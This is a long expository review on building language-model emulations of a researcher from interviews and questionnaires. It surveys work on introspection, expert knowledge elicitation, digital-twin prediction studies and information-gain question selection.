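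Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured individuals' accuracy, which the older work had not done. In three studies, participants each made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with nine attributes listed for every option. They then reported how much weight they thought they had given each attribute, and a statistical model estimated the weights from their choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82.

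Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's stricter standard. Observers saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for estimating that person's weights correctly. The participants' own reports still explained twice as much of the variation in the real weights as the observers' estimates did for homes, and five times as much for films. In the studies of homes, 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 on average, much lower than the actual correlation.

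The two sets of findings are compatible. In the newer studies, participants could see the factors that might matter and knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. In the older ones, the influence was something nobody would think of as a reason, such as an item's position on a table. Adeney can probably say whether verification or delay matters more to her when she compares two treaties. She is less likely to know that she distrusts one of them because of who proposed it. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured, including people's own ratings of their insight, predicted who would do well, so an interviewer can't assume that a reflective researcher will report accurately.

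Original research involves more than weighing listed attributes, so the older evidence is more relevant to it. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 study in which Maier asked people to tie together two cords hanging too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had also received a useless hint earlier, and all of them credited that one. Researchers' accounts of where an idea came from deserve caution for the same reason.

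### How engineers questioned experts

In the 1970s and 1980s, some AI researchers built *expert systems*, programs that gave advice by applying rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms and this test result, suspect this bacterium". Programmers known as knowledge engineers had to get these rules by interviewing human experts. This was so slow that Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, called knowledge acquisition its bottleneck. A common estimate was that a day of interviewing yielded two to five usable rules.

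The psychologist Robert Hoffman, who worked with interpreters of aerial photographs and planners of military airlifts, looked for ways to speed this up. In his version of the structured interview, the engineer first reads the manuals and technical literature and lists everything they contain as short statements. The expert then goes through the list entry by entry, correcting, qualifying and adding. Hoffman compared techniques by how many statements each added to the list per minute of effort. Unstructured conversation added the fewest. Structured interviews added more, as did tasks that withheld some of the usual information or presented unusually hard cases.

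Another group of psychologists and computer scientists, around Nigel Shadbolt, compared interviews with sorting tasks, in which experts sort cards bearing the concepts of their field into piles and explain the piles. The sorting tasks did well compared with interviews for the time they took, and having experts think aloud while solving problems was the least efficient method. Counting the facts each technique produces favours techniques that produce many small ones. It gives little indication of whether the facts are important or peculiar to one expert, and people building expert systems did not need to know whether they were peculiar to one expert.

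Hoffman's procedure carries over to emulation. A developer could have the emulation answer fifty questions on governance and ask Adeney to correct the answers, so that she spends her time only on the wrong ones. Choice blindness is the obvious danger, since she may accept a wrong answer that is plausible and written in her own style. She could avoid this by answering each question briefly before seeing the emulation's version.

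Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied firefighters, developed the *critical decision method* with his colleagues to draw out knowledge that experts do not think to mention. An interview usually takes about two hours and concentrates on a single event. With Adeney, it might go as follows.

1. She chooses a case in which her judgement made a difference, such as the time she abandoned a promising project months before others found the flaw.
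2. She tells the story from beginning to end without interruption.
3. The interviewer tells it back to her, and she corrects mistakes and fills in what is missing.
4. Together they draw up a timeline and mark the points at which her understanding changed or she could have acted differently.
5. The interviewer goes back to each of those points and asks what she noticed, what she was trying to achieve, whether it reminded her of an earlier case and what else she considered.
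6. The interviewer changes the story. What would a new doctoral student have done? Would she have continued if the second result had come out the other way?

Klein's best-known case shows what the fifth step can add. A fire lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on what looked like a small kitchen fire when he felt uneasy and ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed soon afterwards because the main fire was in the basement. At first the lieutenant attributed his decision to a sixth sense. When questioned, he recalled that the room had been too hot for a fire of that size, that it had been too quiet, and that the water had done little.

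Nisbett and Wilson would object that he might have worked this out afterwards, once he knew about the basement, and nobody can rule that out. But clues elicited in an interview can be useful even if their role in the original decision is uncertain. When Klein's colleagues used the method with nurses in intensive care units for newborns, the nurses described early signs of infection that were missing from the textbooks of the time. Hospitals can check such signs against what happens to patients. Adeney's reasons can be checked in a similar way, by adding them to the prompt and seeing whether the emulation scores better on held-out questions. If it does, the reasons are worth keeping even if they are not accurate introspection.

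### What experts leave out

Studies by the educational psychologist Richard Clark and colleagues suggest that experts leave out much of what they do when simply asked to explain it. In one study, trauma surgeons described how to insert a temporary shunt into a damaged leg artery. Those who did so unaided left out nearly 70% of the decision steps, the points at which a surgeon has to choose what to do next. The usual explanation is that practice makes such decisions automatic, so experts no longer notice making them.

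The study involved about ten surgeons, and its complete list of steps came largely from a long, probing interview with one of them, so surgeons describing the operation unaided were also marked down for omitting steps that only that colleague used. Operations also follow an agreed sequence, which research mostly lacks. The study therefore doesn't show that 70% of Adeney's thinking is missing from her account of it, but she plausibly does leave out parts of what she does every week, such as how she decides within a minute that a result is an artefact.

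Adeney knows a great deal about interpretability and will skip steps that practice has made automatic, so the interviewer should slow her down with cases and follow-up questions. She has had no such practice with treaties, and the risk there is that she will express more opinions than she actually holds. Pressing her for more reasons on that topic may lead her to invent some.

### Questioning a researcher

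Concrete cases help with both problems. Adeney has never negotiated a treaty, but she may have declined to sign an open letter, reviewed a paper on verification or argued with a colleague about export controls. Asking what she did and noticed keeps her to things people report well, and recent cases are better than old ones. If she has no such case, the interviewer can give her one to decide, ideally recording her as she works. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon argued that reports made during a task are more trustworthy than later explanations. It also takes little effort to ask a colleague beforehand to guess her reasons, and the interviewer can move on where the colleague guesses right.

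An opening question that does not name the topic is worth a few minutes. For example, an interviewer could ask Adeney what worries her about current AI policy. If she brings up compute caps herself, she is like the people whose answers Converse found to be stable. If she doesn't, her later answers on caps deserve more suspicion.

Jenke and King advise asking the most important question twice in the same survey. Their participants didn't notice the repetition because the surrounding questions looked similar, but a researcher in conversation certainly would. It is more practical to ask Adeney again after a few weeks, and repeating about ten of the most important questions would be enough to show which of her answers to rely on. The interviewer shouldn't show her the earlier answers, because of choice blindness. If her answers match, that doesn't prove she held the view before the first interview,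 because she may remember what she said or have kept thinking about it. Further thinking is harmless if the emulation is meant to represent her from now on.

The interviewer should record the researcher's confidence in a view as a number before she gives her reasons, because constructing a good argument may make her more confident. The number should refer to the view itself rather than her reasons for it. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to feel certain of their reasons whenever those reasons were few, prominent and plausible, whether or not they were correct.

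Finally, the interviewer should offer "I have no view" as an ordinary answer and not press Adeney if she gives it. A first reaction can still be useful if the transcript labels it as one. The entry on AI welfare might read: "Had not considered this before today. Leans towards yes, 55%. Leaned towards no when asked again three weeks later." With this entry in its prompt, the emulation can tell a colleague that Adeney is undecided instead of giving the usual answer in her field.

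## A one-hour interview that did not predict people's decisions

Adeney's colleagues may want her emulation to predict both what she thinks and what she would do. They might ask it whether she would drop a project after one bad result, or take on a student nobody else wants. Su, Liu and Hu (*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, 2026) tested whether interviewing people for an hour about their lives and values helps a language model predict their decisions. The interview made no measurable difference in their tests.

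### The interview and the dilemmas

Forty-six adults took part, most in their twenties. About half lived in North America and the rest in China. A DeepSeek model interviewed each participant. It wrote one core question on each of ten themes, such as fears, coping with stress and conflicts between values, and worded the questions to draw out stories. After reading all ten answers, it picked three to five points that seemed unclear or especially characteristic and asked about each. These follow-ups were *adaptive questions*, which an interviewer chooses or words based on what the person has already said. The model then wrote a summary of the participant's personality.

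Participants then answered 25 dilemmas. They chose between options in 17 of them, gave a rating on a five-point scale in seven and gave a ranking in one. One choice concerned a legal case with too little evidence against the suspect, and the options were in effect to follow the rule, go for the best outcome, take a lawful middle path or defer. Another dilemma was how to respond to a friend who keeps cancelling plans.

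Su and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 different parts of the interview and had it predict each person's answers. They compared these predictions with the guesses GPT-5 made without any information about the person, and with the most common answer among the other participants.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer among the others | 40.7% |
| GPT-5 with no information about the person | 39.2% |
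| GPT-5 with the ten core answers | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 with the full transcript | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 with the personality summary | 38.8% |

Giving the model the full transcript raised its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points over giving it no information, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to +4.1. One question in 25 is 4 percentage points, so the interview could have added at most about one correct answer per person, and it may have slightly lowered accuracy. On the rating questions, GPT-5 came within one point of the person's answer 81% of the time with no information about them and 68% of the time with the full transcript.

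The 26 people in the second group also answered a fixed set of follow-up questions, the same for everyone, so Su and colleagues could compare the two kinds of follow-up on the same people. Accuracy was 39.1% with the core answers alone, 39.4% with the fixed questions added, and 40.2% with the adaptive questions added. The difference between the two kinds of follow-up was a fifth of a question. Adaptive follow-ups gave the better prediction for 12 people and fixed ones for 14. Based on the confidence intervals, the adaptive questions could have added at most 3.5 points and the fixed ones 2.9, both less than one question.

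### What the transcripts contained

Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether their models lacked the relevant facts or failed to use them. Su and colleagues tried to answer this question for their own interviews by having another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the transcripts in two ways.

The first audit covered GPT-5's 453 wrong predictions on the choice questions. The auditor saw the participant's choice and GPT-5's prediction. It first looked for anything in the transcript that favoured the participant's choice over the other options. If it found something, it judged whether GPT-5 had overlooked the passage, failed to connect it with the rest of the transcript or reasoned badly from it. In 85% of the errors, the auditor found nothing that distinguished the options. It attributed only 31 errors, about 7%, to bad reasoning.

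Among those 31 errors, GPT-5 predicted that people in the legal case would release the suspect and keep investigating, but they had chosen something more cautious. It predicted that they would talk things through with the unreliable friend, but they had withdrawn or set a limit. In other cases it predicted solutions that met every obligation, when people had settled for one practical option. This resembles reversion to the average, except that the model defaulted to what a considerate person ought to do, which is not always what most people do.

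An auditor who knows the outcome tends to find too much evidence for it in the transcript. Suppose a participant told the interviewer that she hates confrontation and that honesty matters to her in friendships. The first remark looks like the explanation if the auditor knows that she stopped calling a friend, and the second does if she confronted the friend instead. Either way, the auditor reports that the transcript contained the answer, although nobody could have predicted her decision from it. This bias should make the first audit's figure of 85% too low, if anything.

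In the second audit, which was blind, the auditor read the transcript and the 17 choice questions but not the participant's answers. For every question it recorded whether the transcript contained relevant evidence, how strong that evidence was and which option it favoured. When the auditor accidentally saw one participant's answers, Su and colleagues discarded that reading and had the auditor start again.

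It found relevant evidence in 52% of the 782 cases. Most of this evidence was weak. In 287 cases it was an indirect hint about the person's disposition, in 108 it was a value or habit that clearly applied, and in only nine it was an explicit statement about the kind of situation in the question. The option the evidence favoured matched the person's actual choice 35% of the time, compared with 48% for the majority answer in the same cases.

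The two audits' results are more similar than they seem. In the second audit, 52% of cases had evidence in the transcript, and it pointed to the right option in 35% of those, or about 18% of all cases. The figure was 15% in the first audit, which covered only errors.

Even at 35%, the evidence could be useful, because a random guess among four options would be right 25% of the time, and a weak hint can still improve a prediction that starts from the majority answer. GPT-5 could combine the hint with the majority answer. Its accuracy was 41.0% where the blind auditor found nothing, 42.2% where it found an indirect hint and about 45% where the evidence was stronger. Accuracy rose with the strength of the evidence, but the gain is small and could be chance.

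Su and colleagues also corrected one of their own interpretations. In an earlier version of the paper, with only the first 20 participants, they reported that GPT-5 was right more often when it cited a follow-up answer as its reason, and they took this as a selective benefit of follow-ups. With all 46 participants, GPT-5 was right 44.5% of the time when it cited follow-ups and 39.7% when it cited only core answers. But the majority answer, which uses no interview, scored 47.5% and 40.2% on the same two sets of questions, so GPT-5 had cited follow-ups mainly on questions that were easier anyway.

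### Traits and decision policies

The interviews did help with one task, identifying participants' types on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into 16 personality types using four either-or categories. GPT-5 named two likely types for each participant. One of the two was correct for 15 of the 46 people with the core answers, and for 25 with the adaptive follow-ups. From the contrast with the decision results, Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews elicit *traits*, which are general tendencies such as caution or warmth, but not *decision policies*, which are how a person gets from the details of a situation to a choice. Knowing that Adeney is cautious isn't enough to predict which of two projects she will choose if one might fail and the other might bore her students so much that they leave.

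The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. Participants reported their own MBTI type, the model had two guesses, and the test forces people near the middle of a scale into one category or the other. The confidence interval for the gain runs from 4 to 39 points. Personality psychologists generally prefer the Big Five, which measures five traits on continuous scales. When the model predicted whether each person was high or low on each trait, the follow-ups added 1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

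To capture decision policies, Su and colleagues propose asking about past choices with the same structure as the decisions the model must predict. For the decision about the unreliable friend, an interviewer would ask about the last time someone let the participant down, what the options were and why the participant chose one of them. The proposal is plausible and agrees with the statistical argument for asking about the topic itself. But the study's fixed follow-ups were already closer to this approach, and they produced no gain, even though GPT-5 evidently treated them as relevant, citing them in 59% of its explanations, compared with 38% for the adaptive ones.

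Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*. They interviewed 139 homeowners about windows and doors, and had them rate two mailers and two commercials and rank two sets of three advertising claims. A model predicted each person's responses from the interview. Also giving the model the person's response to the other mailer or commercial, and their reasons, raised the accuracy of predicted ratings from 74.3% to 78.7%. Predicted rankings of the claims were scored on their agreement with the real ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Adding the person's other ranking raised this score only from 0.348 to 0.370, which could be chance.

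Deng and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the extra response how favourably someone judges advertisements in general. This is the person signal described earlier. It helps with ratings but can't help with rankings, because a habit of rating everything highly doesn't change the order. Rankings depend on how someone trades one feature off against another, and the model can learn little about that from a single example. Even when the model also had the person's explanation of the ranking it was predicting, agreement reached only 0.611. Most decisions a colleague would want to predict are more like rankings than ratings.

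Interviews do predict people's views better when they cover the same topic, though. For *HugAgent* (2025), Li, Mo and colleagues interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance or zoning. GPT-4o inferred their views on a topic with 74.7% accuracy from an interview about that topic, and with 58.6% from the same person's interview about another one. It was worse at predicting how new facts would change someone's views, such as a rule that surveillance footage is kept for only two days. Its accuracy was then 63.1% with an interview on the topic and 44.6% with one on another topic. Giving models more of the relevant interview hardly improved these predictions. An interviewer who wants to know what would change Adeney's mind should therefore present her with specific new facts, because the model may not be able to predict her reaction from her current view.

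A study of groups provides similar evidence. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built profiles from how people had played games about sharing and bargaining. The profiles improved simulations of the same kind of game under new rules. They helped unevenly with a different kind of game, and sometimes made the simulation less accurate than using no profile. Profiles with a single well-chosen feature did about as well as complete ones. Na and colleagues predicted how new groups of players would behave, so their results don't show that a person's earlier choices predict their later ones.

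### Reasons to doubt the result

The sample was small, at 46 people, and the results differed between its two groups. Predictions made with the full transcript scored 2.9 points lower than predictions made with no information in the first group, and 3.7 points higher in the second. The majority answer scored 35.8% in the first group and 42.6% in the second. This variation could mask a small gain from the interview, but not a gain of ten points.

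The main analysis used only GPT-5 to predict decisions, and another model might have extracted more from the transcripts. Su and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, which scored 35.7% with the full transcript and 37.2% with no information. The blind audit in effect tested a third model, Claude, which also had to say which option each transcript favoured and did no better.

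Both auditors were AI models. Claude and a second model from a different family agreed in 82% of cases about whether a transcript contained relevant evidence. Claude put the share of errors with no distinguishing evidence at 85%, and the second model put it at 90%. That is reasonable agreement, although two models can make the same mistakes. Human annotators checked only GPT-5's own explanations, and only for the first group.

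The participants typed their answers, and people usually say more aloud. Three transcripts contained core answers that an AI had condensed or rewritten, but excluding those participants changed no conclusion. Longer transcripts did not go with better predictions. One author also had an AI assistant with months of their stored conversations predict their 25 answers. It got 38.8% right, while GPT-5 got 62.8% right using the interview. This was only one person, and the assistant had been exposed to the study's materials, so the result is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that more conversation of any kind would have been enough.

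A more serious problem is that nobody knows how well any model could have done. Su and colleagues did not ask participants the same dilemmas again later, so we don't know how consistently people would have repeated their own answers. The set included five pairs of questions that posed much the same conflict in different words, such as a smaller reward now against a larger one later. Participants took the same side in both questions of a pair only 33% of the time. Judging by the answer options, random choices would have matched a little under 30% of the time. GPT-5, given no information about anyone, was consistent on 60% of the pairs.

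A change of circumstances can be a good reason to choose differently, so these pairs are not true repeats. Studies with true repeats find much more stability. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons over three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time. They did so least when nearly every fact favoured the same patient, and more when the facts were evenly split. The people who changed their answers most were also the hardest to predict. Answers to dilemmas that have more than two options and are written to be difficult could well be less stable.

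The conclusion about decision policies assumes that people have such policies and that the interview failed to bring them out. Perhaps many participants had no settled way of deciding about suspects and unreliable friends, and made up their minds on the spot, like the people in Converse's surveys. If so, better questions would not have helped. Giving participants the same decisions again would have distinguished the two possibilities, because people with a settled policy should decide the same way both times.

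### Why interviews can still improve survey predictions

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, found that two-hour spoken interviews with 1,052 Americans raised a model's accuracy on survey questions from 60.4%, with demographics alone, to 69.4%. This doesn't contradict Su and colleagues, who tested predictions of people's decisions. Many survey questions concern facts and attitudes that people mention when they talk about their lives. Park and colleagues' interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Su and colleagues found an explicit statement in nine of 782 cases.

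The same two-hour interviews also failed to predict choices. Participants played five games for real money, in which they made decisions such as how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average prediction error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.28 with the interview. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so the predictions had room to improve. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what they value, but not how those values affect their behaviour when something is at stake. The interviews did help to predict Big Five traits, which supports the half of Su and colleagues' conclusion that has the least support in Su and colleagues' own data.

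The same transcripts made the same people's attitudes easier to predict, but not their choices, so the interview's length and spoken format are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### A researcher's views and her next project

An interviewer can learn Adeney's opinion of compute caps by asking her, but her answers may not predict what she will choose to work on next. She may sincerely say that she prefers risky, neglected problems, then spend the year extending her best-known result because a student needs a thesis and another laboratory is close to publishing. A model given only her stated preference would predict that she'd choose a risky project.

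An interviewer can learn a good deal that Adeney's publication list doesn't show by asking which projects she turned down: "Last spring, what else could you have started? What did you know about each option at the time, and what would have made you choose another?" The interviewer should collect several such cases. A second ranking helped Deng and colleagues little, so one case is unlikely to be enough. Adeney's explanations may be partly reconstructions, but the options and the outcome are facts that she or her colleagues can often confirm.

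The interviewer can also give Adeney new choices. Keswani and colleagues showed each participant 60 pairs of patients per session and used the choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each fact. Adeney could choose between twenty pairs of short project proposals that vary in risk, cost, novelty and usefulness to her students, and then say how much each consideration mattered. Morris and colleagues found that people report such weights fairly accurately when they can see the attributes. However, hypothetical proposals leave out the thesis deadline and anything else that matters only when the decision is real.

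A researcher's choices of project may be easier or harder to predict than responses to Su and colleagues' dilemmas. Researchers often think about a new project for weeks and argue about it with colleagues, so their choices may be more stable than an answer to an unfamiliar question. But they make few such choices, and each depends on circumstances that won't recur. Su and colleagues advise against delegating value-laden decisions to emulations, and the same caution applies to letting Adeney's emulation allocate her laboratory's budget until someone has tested an emulation on a researcher's real choices. A small test would take little work. The developer could keep three or four of her past choices out of the corpus, describe the options as they stood at the time, and see whether the emulation picks the project she chose more often than a colleague who has read only her papers.

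## Questionnaires against interviews, and fixed against adaptive questions

Suppose Adeney agrees to spend four hours answering questions for her emulation. In one hour she could rate about a hundred statements or talk through perhaps a dozen topics. The interviewer could prepare every question in advance or choose each one based on her earlier answers. Researchers have compared these options on members of the public. The format has generally mattered less than how closely the questions matched those the model later had to answer.

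### What two and a half hours of survey answers add

The largest public test of questionnaires uses Twin-2K-500, the dataset Ahn and colleagues used to estimate how much of an answer is stable. Its 2,058 American participants answered about 500 questions in four waves, which took them 2.42 hours on average (Toubia 2025, *Twin-2K-500*). More than half of the questions came from personality tests. Others measured reasoning ability, patience and attitudes to risk.

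Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, added a demographic simulation, which the first test of emulations built from these records lacked. They invited the same people back for the 19 studies that Ahn and colleagues reanalysed, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation, and 1,784 people took part. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions in the role of each participant. Accuracy was 1 minus the average distance between the predicted and real answers, as a share of the scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the prediction scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

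| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of about 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record raised accuracy by 0.002 over the demographic facts, which could be due to chance. The correlation improved more but was still low. It measures, for each of 164 outcomes, whether the model predicted higher answers for the people who gave higher answers.

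Peng and colleagues give an example of how one measure can improve without the other. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, while a model given their full records predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point each time, but only the second correctly predicts which person feels less in control. Getting that order right would help someone choosing which of two researchers to invite as a critic of compute caps, but it is much less useful to a colleague who wants to know what Adeney herself thinks of the caps.

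Predictions from the full record were also closer to the demographic simulation's predictions than to people's real answers, with average differences of 0.132 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1. They varied less from person to person than the real answers did in 154 of the 164 outcomes.

The records themselves were part of the problem, as Ahn and colleagues' regression also suggests. Peng and colleagues gave a conventional machine-learning model the same records and up to 650 other participants' answers to each question, and the correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. Two and a half hours of well-established psychological tests are apparently of little use for predicting how someone will react to a particular news article or job advertisement.

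### Why other studies found larger gains

Park and colleagues' study of 1,052 Americans looks much more favourable to self-reports, since emulations based on interviews were clearly more accurate than those based on demographics. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, adding survey answers to the interviews raised accuracy a little further, from 83% to 86% of the rate at which people reproduced their own answers.

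The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference, since stronger models did no better on the 19 studies.

The way each team computed correlations explains some of the difference. Park and colleagues correlated each person's answers with the predictions across questions, and Peng and colleagues correlated them across people. Suppose Adeney answers three questions with 1, 4 and 7, a colleague answers 3, 4 and 5, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6 for both. Across questions, the correlation is 1 for each of them, because the model predicts higher answers for the statements that most people endorse. But it predicts the same answer for both people on every question, so its predictions don't distinguish them. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, computed both kinds of correlation on Twin-2K-500. The correlations across questions were medium to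 large. Most of those across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the 17 tasks they were no better than chance.

This doesn't explain the gap in accuracy, because both teams compared accuracy with a demographic simulation. The gap more likely comes from the overlap between Park and colleagues' interviews and the General Social Survey, which both cover politics, values and family life. Peng and colleagues deliberately tested people on new subjects. Many of their outcomes were reactions to something participants had just seen, and a record of personality tests contains little about such reactions.

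*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) supports the same conclusion with data from a German household panel. The researchers gave three open-weight models up to 728 earlier answers from each of 500 people, along with 38 background facts. On 183 held-out questions, adding the earlier answers to the background facts raised accuracy by an average of 5.2 percentage points and the correlation across people by about 0.22. The best correlation was 0.590, three times the figure in Peng and colleagues' studies.

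Kinzinger and Hartmann conclude that the volume of answers drives quality and suggest that the panel's questions reveal more about individuals than personality tests do. But they created the held-out set by splitting one pool of questions at random, so the 728 answers included many about the same jobs, homes and families as the held-out ones. Volume may matter here mainly because a prompt with more answers is more likely to include one close to the target.

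Zhang and Ma varied relevance more directly by having models predict people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire from different parts of each person's record. Using only the answers most relevant to the Big Five traits worked nearly as well as using the full record, and occasionally better. This fits the statistical argument for asking about the topic itself.

Kinzinger and Hartmann sorted the held-out questions by how well a model did with no information about the person. Adding the person's earlier answers raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third of the questions, but by only 2.2 points on the easiest third. The easy questions were mostly ones where people gave the usual answer anyway, so the result is encouraging for emulating someone with unusual views.

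### How to arrange the answers

The same answers can go into a prompt word for word or as a summary. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that, with all 728 answers included, the original questions and answers beat a written summary for every model, by up to 9.8 points. The summaries lost detail. For example, one woman had marked "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about getting annoyed when others take attention away from her, but her summary said only that she does not get annoyed.

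In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) got a better result from rewriting by having a model sort 100 people's Twin-2K-500 records into three profiles: background (who someone is and what they know and believe), decision procedure (how they approach choices) and evaluation (what they value). Predictions from these profiles were more accurate than predictions from the raw records, by 1.27 points with one small model and 1.19 points with another.

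Most of that gain came from the evaluation profile and from questions about whether people would buy a product at a given price. The evaluation profile drew on people's earlier answers about what they would pay, so the sorting may have helped mainly by making the most relevant evidence easier for the model to find. The pricing questions were one of 17 tasks but made up a third of the scored items. When Ye and colleagues weighted every task equally, the overall gain remained significant for only one of the two models. Adding the decision-procedure profile brought no significant overall gain, but a model had inferred that profile from test scores and self-descriptions rather than from observations of people making decisions.

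A developer with a few hours of Adeney's answers has little reason to choose between the two approaches, because the full transcript fits easily into a prompt and they can put the passages closest to the question at the top.

A low average error can make an emulation seem to capture the individual better than it does, however the developer arranges the material. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 and three open models read people's social media posts and fill in a Big Five questionnaire as those people. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions. The models did best on people near the middle of each trait and often gave middling scores to people at the extremes.

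Suppose 80 people out of 100 score 3 on a trait, ten score 1.5 and ten score 4.5. A model that always answers 3 has an average error of 0.3, but it is wrong by 1.5 about each of the other 20 people. Similarly, an emulation of Adeney could do well on average by giving her field's usual answers, so the questions on which she disagrees with her field need a separate score.

### Choosing questions by expected information gain

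If the topic matters most, the interviewer needs a way to pick the questions that bear on it. Statisticians measure uncertainty about an answer by its *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability of each. A yes-or-no answer at 50–50 has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain one has 0. The *expected information gain* of a question is the amount by which asking it should reduce the entropy of the answer one wants to predict:

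gain(x) = H(Z) − Σₖ P(Yₓ = k) · H(Z | Yₓ = k)

Here Z is the answer to the target question, Yₓ is the answer to candidate question x, and k runs over the possible replies to x.

Suppose an interviewer wants to predict whether Adeney would support licences for large training runs. He thinks she is equally likely to belong to either of two groups of researchers. In the first group 90% support licences, and in the second 10% do, so his uncertainty about her answer is 1 bit. He has time to ask only one of three questions.

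| Candidate question | Yes in group 1 | Yes in group 2 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does training compute predict dangerous abilities? | 80% | 20% | 0.17 bits |
| Is catastrophic risk from AI worth serious attention? | 90% | 80% | 0.01 bits |
| Do you prefer to work alone? | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

If Adeney answers yes to the first question, the probability that she belongs to the first group rises from 50% to 80%. The probability that she supports licences becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, which has an entropy of 0.83 bits. If she answers no, it becomes 26%, which has the same entropy. The expected gain from the question is therefore 1 − 0.83, or 0.17 bits.

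The second question sounds closer to the subject, but both groups mostly say yes. The third divides researchers evenly but still reveals nothing about licences. Kinzinger and Hartmann ran into this problem when they ranked their 728 questions by the entropy of people's answers. They expected the questions on which people differ most to be the most useful, but questions picked at random did just as well. They acknowledge that relevance to the target might have been a better criterion.

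The interviewer can use the formula to choose a whole set of questions in advance, averaging over all the answers Adeney might give. He can also use it adaptively, by choosing one question, hearing her answer, updating the probabilities and calculating again.

*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) replaced the two groups with the 2,058 people in Twin-2K-500. Before the interview, GPT-5-mini estimates the probability that each of them would give each possible answer to each question. The system first represents a new person as a weighted mixture of their profiles. After each reply, it multiplies each profile's weight by the probability that the profile would have given that reply, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. It predicts answers to unasked questions by taking the weighted average of the profiles' answers. It then asks the question that should leave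 the least uncertainty about the targets.

They tested this on 17,692 people from an international survey of values, with five questions as targets and 86 others available to ask. They measured log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the system gave to the person's real answer. Lower is better, and giving the four options equal probability scores 1.386.

| Questions asked | Random questions | Fixed set chosen in advance | Adaptive choice |
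|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.033 | 1.039 | 1.019 |
| 10 | 1.022 | 1.020 | 1.006 |
| 15 | 1.015 | 0.991 | 1.001 |
| 20 | 1.010 | 0.977 | 0.999 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.998 |

Adaptive choice was best with five or ten questions, but by 15 the fixed set did better. All these differences are small. At 20 questions, the fixed set's log loss corresponds to a typical probability of 37.6% for the correct answer, compared with 36.8% for adaptive choice. Asking all 86 questions gave a log loss of 0.998, or about 36.9%, so the fixed set's 20 well-chosen questions worked better than all 86.

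Wang and colleagues also ran the system on artificial people generated from the profiles. Adaptive choice beat the fixed set at every number of questions short of all 86. They suggest the result was different with real people because nobody matches a profile exactly. The adaptive system settles on a group of profiles that fits the first few answers, then picks questions that distinguish between its members. If the group is wrong, it wastes the later questions. A fixed set covers a wider range and so makes up for early mistakes.

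This is a particular concern with Adeney. A developer could use emulations of her colleagues as the profiles and ask her the questions on which they disagree. But her objection to compute caps comes from her own work on interpretability, and perhaps none of her colleagues shares it. If she says she opposes caps, an adaptive system may group her with the researchers who oppose all regulation and never ask the question that would reveal her support for inspections.

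A language model can also write its own questions instead of choosing from a list. Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues tried this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), on tasks such as recommending articles and judging moral cases. Users' answers to the model's questions were often more informative than instructions or labelled examples they had supplied unprompted, and users found answering less work. Those comparisons show that asking questions helps, but not whether the model's questions are better than a good list prepared in advance, which is the alternative for Adeney.

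### A direct comparison of fixed and adaptive interviews

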